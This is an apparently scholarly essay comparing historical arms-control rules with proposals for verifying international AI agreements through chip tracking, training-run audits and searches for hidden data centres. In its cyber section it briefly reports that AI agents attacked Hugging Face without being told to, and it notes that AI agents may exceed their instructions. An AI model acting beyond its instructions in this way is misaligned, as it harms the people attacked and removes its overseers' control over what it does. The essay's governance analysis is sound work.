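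The ban expired on 4 September 1905. China had ratified it in November 1904, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, so it belonged for less than ten months. Governments met again only in 1907, and by then several had started to see aircraft as useful weapons. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia stayed out of the renewed ban. Britain, which had refused the first one, now joined because it feared that aircraft would weaken its naval supremacy. A weapon's expected power can therefore lead some countries to oppose a ban and those that expect to lose from the weapon to support it.

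The 1907 renewal was to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never took place, so the ban is formally still in force among the few states that accepted it. According to lagen.nu, delegates also amended the existing rule of land warfare against attacking undefended towns to cover attacks "by whatever means". Unlike the balloon ban, this amendment had no expiry date.

The word "undefended" came from a time when an army had to fight its way into a town. A city with a garrison counted as defended even though its guns could do little against bombers. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the drafters failed to anticipate this weakness. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and by 1918 every major power in the First World War had bombed enemy cities.

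A commission of jurists drafted better rules in 1923. These rules would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians, injure non-combatants or destroy non-military private property, but no major power adopted them. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Some governments objected that airliners could be converted into bombers, an early version of the dual-use problem.

Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, mainly because they feared retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre describe how this restraint ended in August 1940, when German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the Blitz. States did not agree on detailed treaty rules for bombing targets on land until 1977.

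The failed texts gave later lawyers precedents to cite, and defenders of early rules see some value in that. The League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court relied on the draft in 1963 when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the 1977 negotiators also knew about the civilians killed in London, Dresden, Tokyo and many other cities, and nobody can show that they would have written weaker rules without the failures of 1899, 1907 and 1923.

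### Gas shells

In 1899, before any army had gas shells, most of the governments at The Hague agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The drafters had guessed that armies would deliver gas in projectiles, so the wording did not cover Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in April 1915. Arguably, it also did not cover shells that scattered shrapnel as well as gas, since gas was not their sole object. The chlorine attack may still have been illegal, because the Hague rules on land warfare separately forbade poison.

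Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, by common estimates, and injured many more. In 1925 the Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which closed the loophole over how gas was delivered. It also banned the use of germs as weapons. But armies could still make and store chemical weapons, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to stop complying if an enemy broke the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned production, possession and transfer and, as Trabucco notes, gave an international organisation powers to inspect.

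The political scientist Richard Price argues that the ban on gas survived its mass violation because states had already brought gas under legal control in 1899. This is plausible, because the violators felt obliged to make excuses. Germany defended its use of canisters partly on the wording of the text, so it probably thought the text mattered. But the First World War gave the negotiators of 1925 strong reasons to act, and they might well have banned gas without any earlier declaration.

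### Submarines

The traditional law of naval war was older than the submarine. It required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship, and allowed the warship to sink it only after taking the crew and passengers to safety. A large surface ship could do this, but a submarine had to surface first, which gave up its main protection, and it had little room for anyone it rescued. Germany tried to follow the rule early in the First World War, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a submarine on the surface.

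Governments therefore knew about the problem when they met in Washington in 1922, but they still wrote the old requirements into a draft treaty. It obliged a submarine that could not meet them to let the merchant ship go. According to Watts, the American delegation received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for limits on submarines and 4,000 supporting their free use. France did not ratify the treaty, so it never took effect. Conferences in London adopted similar rules in 1930 and 1936.

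No major navy followed the 1936 submarine rules in the Second World War. At Nuremberg the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but did not punish him for it, because the Allied navies had fought in much the same way. Watts finds that submarines today operate under few rules beyond those that apply to all weapons.

By 1922 the drafters had evidence from four years of war, but they still produced a rule that no submarine commander could safely obey. Britain, and at times the United States, had wanted to abolish submarines because they threatened large surface fleets. Watts cites the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thinks the rules were an attempt to make submarines useless after states had refused to ban them. Waiting for evidence does not help if the people who write the rule want it to be unworkable.

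### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came before genetic engineering, but biological weapons already existed. Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all developed such weapons. Lamberth and Scharre still count the convention among the successful pre-emptive rules, along with the bans on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space.

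The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins, however produced, of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Its drafters avoided the mistake of 1899 by not listing germs or delivery systems. At later conferences the parties confirmed that this wording covers genetic engineering and other new techniques, so they have never had to amend the definition.

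The convention lacks a way to catch cheats. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, partly because it thought the weapons had little battlefield use, and Western governments were willing to accept a ban without inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

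The parties have tried to repair the convention several times. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but many governments do not send them. Between 1995 and 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have allowed visits and investigations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to expose cheats while putting the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories at risk. In 2022 the parties created a working group to look at verification again, but the convention still has no inspectors.

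Critics of early rules can fairly call this lock-in, because the parties have known about the gap for decades and a few of them can block any fix. But waiting would not clearly have been better. The Soviet Union already had its programme before 1972 and would probably not have accepted inspectors then, so the realistic alternative may have been no convention at all.

### Weak encryption for export

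Rules about software can also last longer than anyone intended. During the Cold War the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick export approval for mass-market programs with secret keys no longer than 40 bits. The agreement came when online shopping and banking, later the most important use of encryption, barely existed. Netscape soon offered one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

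Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. At the same speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^22 years. The 40-bit limit was meant to let American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but others could break the keys too. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using mostly ordinary workstations.

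In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits, after years of complaints from American companies that were losing foreign sales. That fixed the law in eight years, but programmers had already built export-grade encryption into web servers and browsers, and many left it there so that their products would still work with older ones.

In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the same network as a victim could trick a browser and a website into using an export-grade 512-bit key, though both could use much stronger ones. The export limit was 512 bits for keys that set up a connection, which are longer than those that encrypt the messages. The attacker could then break the key in hours on rented computers, for about $100. Logjam, a related attack published in May, needed a week of preparation, after which each connection took about a minute to break.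 It worked against about 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular. Browser makers then removed the weak options.

This is the clearest case of lock-in, although the term usually describes a rule that someone defends. No government or company defended the weak keys after 2000. They survived because engineers had written the rule into products and few people had a reason to remove it. The harm is hard to measure because researchers carried out the published attacks as demonstrations, and nobody knows how often criminals or intelligence agencies used the same attacks.

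An AI rule that prescribes a technical method could persist in the same way if, for example, developers built a required filter or test format into their systems and others came to depend on it. A rule that only requires a company to report incidents would create far fewer such dependencies.

### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they agree to control. In December 2013, its 41 members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list, after journalists and researchers had found that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

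The negotiators defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. They placed controls on the systems used to create, deliver and operate this software, and on the technology needed to develop it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, so a traveller with an infected phone would not be breaking the law.

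Security researchers need that technology too. Suppose a researcher in Germany finds a flaw in an American company's product. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the company with an explanation. By sending it, she may have exported controlled technology. The list exempted published information, but a responsible researcher keeps a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, so the exemption would not cover what she sent.

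In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the controls. Companies and researchers sent it more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and it never put that version into force. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, which awards researchers prizes for finding flaws, because of doubts about how Japan applied the controls. The United States then asked the other governments to change the list, but a first attempt in 2016 achieved little. In December 2017 the governments exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022.

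Fixing the controls took four years from their adoption. The damage was probably modest, partly because the United States had waited, although researchers cannot count the flaws that people decided not to report. The controls may also have done some good. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company. But the controls did not end the spyware trade, and one of the best-known later suppliers, NSO Group, is based in Israel, which does not belong to the arrangement.

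Export rules for AI models that find software flaws would meet the same difficulty.

### The cases compared

In the table, "years to repair" runs from the adoption of the rule to the first change that dealt with the main error.

| Rule | Maturity at adoption | Error made | Years to repair | Harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | First use | Left out bullets that expand without exploding | 31 | Severe wounds, mainly in colonial wars |
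| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Small-scale use of balloons; aeroplanes only predicted | Lapsed after five years; the 1907 rules protected only "undefended" towns | 78 | Mass bombing of cities |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Prediction | Covered only projectiles | 26 for use, 94 for production | About 90,000 deaths in the First World War |
| Submarines, 1922 to 1936 | Widespread use | Made submarines surface and give up their protection | Not repaired | Attacks without warning on merchant ships |
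| Biological weapons, 1972 | Several state programmes, limited use | No inspections | Not repaired after 54 years | Secret Soviet programme; at least 66 deaths in Sverdlovsk |
| 40-bit encryption for export, 1992 | Before widespread online commerce | Required weak keys | 8 in law, 23 in software | Exposed connections; number of thefts unknown |
| Intrusion software, 2013 | Commercial use by some governments | Covered defensive research | 4 | Some research delayed or abandoned |

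The harm column does not measure harm caused by the rules. The 1899 declaration on gas did not cause the gas deaths at Ypres, and soldiers would probably have suffered at least as much without it. Only the two software rules clearly did damage, by making products weaker and discouraging people from reporting flaws. The weapons rules mostly failed because armies could evade or ignore them.

That difference matters for the fear that early rules will lock in mistakes. A poorly fitting weapons rule tends to lose its force, because an army that badly wants the weapon will find a way around it. Companies have to follow export controls, so a mistake in them has practical effects at once. Rules for commercial AI would be more like export controls than like the Hague declarations.

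### What made repair possible

Expiry dates force governments to review a rule, but the date has to fit the schedule of diplomatic conferences. The balloon ban ended in September 1905 and delegates signed its successor in October 1907, leaving 25 months without a ban. If a rule lapses when governments cannot agree on a replacement, states that never wanted it only have to wait. The 1907 delegates instead made the new ban last until a future conference. This preserved the text, but the powers it was meant to restrain did not join.

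Regular review conferences avoid the gap because the old rule stays in force while states discuss changes. Watts explains that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lets states add or amend protocols at such conferences. Fifteen years passed before the first one, which produced the ban on blinding lasers. The parties have since planned a review every five years.

But a review conference can only do what its members allow. Preparatory meetings between 1997 and 2001 discussed new rules on small bullets, including an international centre for testing the wounds they cause, but governments refused even to put the subject on the next conference's agenda. Those governments decide by consensus, as do the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, who have met regularly without agreeing on inspections.

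A list or annex is usually easier to amend than a treaty. The Wassenaar governments revise their lists every year, so they could add an exemption for security researchers without reopening the whole arrangement. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its annex of listed chemicals by a simpler procedure than the one for its main text. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the annex did not list. The parties added Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. The convention's general ban on poisons meant as weapons already covered them, but listing them added duties to declare them and accept inspections.

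Rules that define what they cover by its purpose need less repair. The definition in the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted through more than 50 years of rapid progress in biology. But purpose is hard to check. A fermenter in a vaccine factory can also grow anthrax, and Biopreparat used its civilian work as cover. The controls on intrusion software instead described what a tool does, which an official can verify more easily, but they also covered honest users. The 2017 amendment solved part of this problem by adding exemptions based on purpose.

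All of these devices need someone influential who wants the rule repaired. Large American companies lobbied to change the encryption limits, which lost them money, and the intrusion controls, which made extra work for them. They got the encryption limits changed in eight years and the intrusion controls in four, while the weapons rules in the table that states did repair took at least 26. By contrast, drug companies and defence laboratories had reasons to resist inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, and no equally influential industry was losing money because there were no inspections.

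### How far the cases can be trusted

Seven rules are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. The scholars who defend early rules chose three cases for their variety from the six in a wider project on timing, according to the Oxford University seminar notice. The two software controls are well known because they went wrong, while early rules that worked quietly attract less study. One example is the 1980 ban on weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays, such as glass. Watts finds that it has 115 parties and a fairly good record, but armies had never used such weapons widely, so they gave up almost nothing.

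That example supports another explanation for the whole record. Watts argues that a weapon's qualities largely determine whether states will accept and keep a rule. He considers how effective and new it is, how widely militaries have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts the existing order, and how notorious it has become. Submarines were effective and widely deployed, so they were hard to regulate in 1922 and again in 1936. Timing still matters on this view, because deployment increases with time, but starting early would not have preserved a rule against a weapon that navies thought they needed.

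The verdict on a rule also depends on the date of the judgment. In 1898 the ban on explosive bullets looked like a failure, because Britain had found a way around it. By 1907 it looked like the start of a successful body of law, and by 2015 Watts could describe its wording as obsolete. The rules on bombing would have seemed worthless in 1945 and somewhat better after 1977. A theory is hard to disprove if any later improvement counts as a success, because its supporters can always ask for more time.

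Defenders of early rules apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They concede that the campaign for a ban before first use appears to have failed, but expect its work on definitions and human control to be useful if governments become more willing to act. The description of autonomous weapons that states agreed in September 2026 could prove useful in this way, though if the 1923 air rules are any guide, that might take half a century.

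## Whether arms control can work for AI

Watts largely believes that a weapon's own qualities decide whether states will limit it, which would mean diplomats can do little to change the outcome. Lamberth and Scharre accept much of this view but add conditions that negotiators can partly influence, such as how clear a rule is and whether anyone can check that others obey it. Checking compliance is usually the hardest condition to meet for AI.

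### When arms control succeeds

According to Lamberth and Scharre, governments weigh how horrible a weapon seems against how useful it is. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians along with soldiers, or tempts a country to strike first in a crisis. They consider military value the most important influence on whether governments want a limit. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons can cause far more suffering, but the nuclear powers consider them uniquely valuable and keep them.

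A limit that governments want can still fail for practical reasons. It must be clear what the limit allows and forbids. The parties must also be able to keep their own forces within it, which Germany failed to do when its crews bombed London by mistake in 1940. Each side needs some way to see whether the others comply, through inspectors or its own intelligence agencies. Agreement is also easier when fewer countries have to agree. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could settle many questions between themselves.

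Fear of retaliation does much to keep states complying with an agreement once it exists. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A government's threat to retaliate is credible only if it can detect cheating.

### A nuclear launch ban and a limit on cyberattacks

These conditions give very different results for two possible rules on AI.

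| Condition | Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Limit on cyberattacks by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived horror | Extreme | Usually low, but higher for attacks on hospitals or power grids |
| Military value | Low for most governments | High, especially for spying |
| Clarity | Good for the launch decision, poor for AI that advises on it | Poor, because spying and sabotage can start with the same break-in |
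| Ability to comply | Good | Doubtful, because AI agents may exceed their instructions |
| Verification | Very poor | Poor, because victims may not know who attacked them |
| Parties needed | Nine nuclear-armed states | Dozens of states, and criminals would not take part |

The nuclear ban's only weakness is verification. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. But most governments would gain little by cheating, because a leader who lets software launch missiles gives up personal control over them. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built its Perimeter system. Faster missiles could make that fear more common, and rivals might not notice if a government then abandoned the ban.

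The cyber rule does poorly on almost every condition. AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July without being told to, which suggests that a government could break the rule unintentionally. A narrower ban on attacking hospitals and power grids would be clearer and probably more popular. In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed on a voluntary norm against deliberately damaging critical infrastructure. But that December, hackers whom Western governments link to Russian military intelligence cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

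### What nuclear inspectors count

Many proposals for checking AI agreements borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for use in checking AI agreements. IAEA inspectors mainly count plutonium and uranium. Their unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium).

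The method resembles bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find only 201 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than a significant quantity. But measurements are never exact, and at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals, dust samples and satellite images.

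Fissile material suits this method because it is hard to make, gives off radiation that instruments can identify, and can be in only one place at a time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that large clusters of AI chips are similar in important ways. They use a lot of electricity, inspectors can count the chips, and few companies can make the chips. Each dual-use good controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

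Model weights are harder to account for than plutonium. If thieves take 8 kg of plutonium, the owner has 8 kg less, but if they copy a model's weights, the owner still has the original and inspectors find nothing missing. Research methods are even harder to account for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes securing the algorithms and data that leading laboratories hold, but predicts that this would only delay forbidden research.

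The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is also fairly stable because it depends on physics, while better methods steadily reduce the computing needed for a given AI capability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach one standard of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a dangerous capability that now takes 10,000 chips would take 625 after three years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of chips they treated as significant, so they would have more and more sites to check.

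### From the bomb to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States dropped nuclear bombs on two Japanese cities in August 1945. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

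The Baruch Plan failed while only one country had the bomb, so acting before a weapon spreads does not guarantee agreement. The main obstacle was that the two sides disagreed about who should take the first risk. They already had evidence of the danger, since everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came after five countries had nuclear weapons, but it was early for nearly all the others. It let those five keep their weapons for the time being. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. The treaty probably helped, although American promises to defend allies also gave several countries less reason to build a bomb.

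Diplomats had 23 years between the first atomic bomb and the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because bomb material is difficult to produce. They may also have some time to negotiate rules on advanced chips, as long as only a few companies can make them. They will not have that time with model weights, because published models have recently matched the leading closed ones within three to eight months. An agreement on large chip clusters could therefore come fairly late and still be useful, but a rule against publishing dangerous weights has to be in place before they are published.

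The agency also existed for eleven years before the treaty that gave it most of its work. It had started to develop inspection methods and train staff by the time governments agreed on the wider commitments.

### Inspecting a civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison for the AI industry, because private companies make most of the goods it covers and nearly all their customers are civilians. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and factories now use it to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Plants at sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year are open to routine inspection.

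Inspectors compare a plant's records with its equipment and may take samples. The company can cover equipment that would reveal a trade secret if it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 such visits a year. Because the visits are routine, being inspected does not imply that a company is suspected of cheating. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none is known to have done so.

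AI agreements could use similar thresholds to leave small companies alone. The convention also gives countries a reason to join by restricting trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and AI agreements could copy this. Belfield proposes that only countries with certified oversight of advanced AI should be allowed to import the best chips. Such a rule might appeal to countries that rely on imports, but it would put less pressure on China as its own chip industry improves.

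Chip clusters are in one respect harder to inspect than chemical plants, because a cluster can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one in minutes, and its owner can delete the records. A plant that switches from plastics to nerve agents needs different equipment and may leave chemical traces. Inspectors would therefore need to check how a cluster's chips are used, as well as count them.

### How inspectors could check AI development

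*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions: whether the developer trained the model as it claims, whether the model meets the agreed requirements, what else the chips in known data centres did, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will look for a way to do so where inspectors are least able to check.

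The simplest proposal is for countries to declare their data centres and admit foreign inspectors, who would count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately. They favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

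The chips could also report their own location and how much computing they do. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Other proposals would have chips count their own calculations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for chips that stop working at a fixed limit, but acknowledges that such hardware is not ready.

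To make a training run open to inspection, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, which does not reveal the weights. Inspectors would later choose some intervals at random, and both sides would rerun them on computers they trust. If the results matched the fingerprints, the developer's account of those intervals would probably be true. If the developer had lied about 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 50 would expose at least one lie about 92 per cent of the time. If it had lied about 1 per cent, the chance would be only about 39 per cent.

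Inspectors would then have to account for the remaining computing time. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of them, 1.08 million remain unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, that is enough time for about 1.6 × 10^24 operations. This is well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but seven such data centres working together could exceed it.

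Hidden data centres are probably the biggest gap in verification. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as violations require less computing power, searches for these sites will fail before other checks do. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Even so, nuclear inspectors who regularly visited Iraq's declared sites learned of its large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

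These methods would also do little to verify compliance with either of the two rules compared above. Baker and colleagues deal mainly with projects that use thousands of chips for months, while an AI system that launches missiles or breaks into a network might need only a few chips. Limits on large training runs could delay the next generation of cyber models, but they would not show how an army uses the models it already has.

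### What inspectors could use today

Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are among the least developed. The table combines these ratings with the other studies.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Where declared chips are | Usable now | Needs access to sensitive sites |
| Satellite images and power records | Large hidden data centres | Usable now | Misses small sites |
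| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Usable with little preparation | A small, loyal group may keep a secret |
| Chip register and location checks | Where new chips go | Near term | Covers older chips poorly |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs research | Both sides must trust the computers |
| Secure meters on chips | How much computing took place | Needs research | A state laboratory might defeat them |
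| Joint approval by several governments | Whether all of them allowed a run | Speculative | Nobody has built a prototype |

Some of the most promising results come from tests in which the computers' owners cooperate. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has tested it systematically against owners who disguise their work. Owners could also divide a large training run among many cloud companies. Ansari cites a model by RAND researchers in which a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations is split into 58 jobs of 10^22, each of which might fall below a reporting limit.

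The meters on chips may not need to be perfectly secure. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably open a chip and alter its meter, but doing this to thousands of chips would be very expensive. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that shows evidence of tampering, much as an IAEA seal can't keep people out of a room but shows that someone has entered. The larger danger is that a government could secretly alter the design before the factory makes the chips.

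### Why research may have to start before talks

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters. Installing the new chips in enough data centres would take another four years. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the Geneva group's three-year mandate of 2023 and two-year mandate of 2026 combined. If governments began the research only after signing a treaty, the treaty would lack one of its most useful checks in its first years.

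Governments could also lose the power to require the new hardware during the delay. They have that power today because so few companies make advanced chips, but China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari thinks governments may keep this power for about as long as the hardware would take to develop.

Nuclear testing is a precedent for developing verification before agreeing on a full ban. In 1963 the main powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, partly because they disagreed about how to verify an underground ban. An international group of scientists began designing a seismic monitoring network in 1976 and tested it repeatedly before states adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996. That treaty has still not entered into force, so good monitoring did not win over every government. But without monitoring, opponents could have objected that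 cheating was undetectable, as some states did in 1995 when they refused to ban the production of blinding lasers.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' ability to verify an agreement can decide whether it is politically possible. Early research on verification could therefore change what governments are willing to discuss, and most of it would also help them enforce their own laws.

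Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about acting without new technology. They argue that governments with enough political will could make up for its absence by giving inspectors more physical access. That might work after a frightening incident. In ordinary times, though, few governments would want a rival's inspectors stationed beside their most advanced computers.

### How inspections can expose secrets

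The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, see this reluctance as an important obstacle to arms control in general. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but the same information may help a rival defeat that country. To prove that a drone waits for human approval, for example, an army might have to show software that also reveals how to jam the drone. Such fears are reasonable, because US officials told reporters in 1999 that American spies had worked among the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq.

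Ideally, an arms inspection would show whether a country is complying with a treaty and reveal nothing else. American inspectors came close to this ideal under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the container, without seeing the warheads. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure what an AI system will do.

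Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected area that can prove which program ran without revealing its data. According to Ansari, this protection does not yet cover many H100 chips working together, as a large training run requires. Baker and colleagues suggest jointly guarded computers that would analyse sensitive data and report only whether the developer had complied. Both sides would have to examine these machines closely, because a hidden flaw could leak the data or falsify the result.

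Inspectors could also limit large-scale training without access to a developer's code. They could let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but could not efficiently help train a very large model. Scher and Thiergart think modest changes to existing equipment would be enough, although training methods that need less communication could weaken the limit.

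These ideas suit commercial data centres better than weapons. A company wants to protect its weights and customer data, and inspectors can often learn what they need without seeing either. With an autonomous weapon, inspectors usually need to examine the software that an army most wants to hide. Governments might still accept that exposure if they feared an unchecked rival more, as the superpowers eventually did with missiles.

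### Whether AI is too general to control

Some sceptics think that even perfect inspections would not make arms control work for AI, because AI is closer to electricity than to a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre accept much of this. They compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments agreeing not to industrialise, and doubt that any agreement could keep AI as a whole from spreading. Ansari cites a stronger version by Mueller, who regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing. On this view, governments could control it only by controlling nearly all computing, which is unrealistic.

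Lamberth and Scharre reply that governments can limit one use of a general technology without controlling the whole technology. The Hague declaration on gas did not restrict chemistry, and the submarine rules did not restrict engines. Those rules failed because of how armies and navies used the weapons in war, not because anyone was unsure what a submarine was.

They suggest two ways to avoid inspecting software. One is to limit something visible. If governments fear swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. The other is to regulate behaviour that other countries can see, such as how close a crewless warship may come to another vessel. The model for this second approach is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other.

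A ban on all small armed drones would be easier to check but much less attractive, because Russia and Ukraine would have to give up weapons they now depend on. A rule on behaviour would restrict armed forces less, but they can change a ship's behaviour overnight with new software. Devices that detect such changes could warn other countries, though a routine update during a crisis might then look like preparation for war.

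The reply to the sceptics is therefore convincing for uses that are visible or have little military value, but much less so for militarily useful software that an army can install on equipment it already has.

### Agreements without a treaty

Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states follow it. Germany used poison gas in the First World War despite a binding declaration, while some informal limits have held fairly well. One example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, set up by seven governments in 1987 and now with 35 members. They agree to be especially strict about exporting missiles that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Members apply the regime through their own export laws, without a treaty or inspectors. It helped stop a missile that Argentina was developing with foreign partners, though North Korea and Iran still built large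 arsenals.

Informal rules are also easy to reinterpret. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat many large drones less strictly under the Missile Technology Control Regime, after other members had not agreed to change the guidelines. The decision let it respond quickly to a technology the original rules had not anticipated, but weakened a limit that other members were still following.

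Countries have sometimes limited their weapons without a written agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet during the First World War without any agreement.

This record gives some hope for the American and Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The statement's lack of legal force may matter less than whether both governments still think it serves their interests. But the parties to older informal limits could often check whether the other side was respecting them, for example by tracking satellite tests or examining captured bayonets, whereas neither America nor China can see who or what decides on nuclear use inside the other's command. The two governments could at least use their new dialogue to agree on what would count as a violation.
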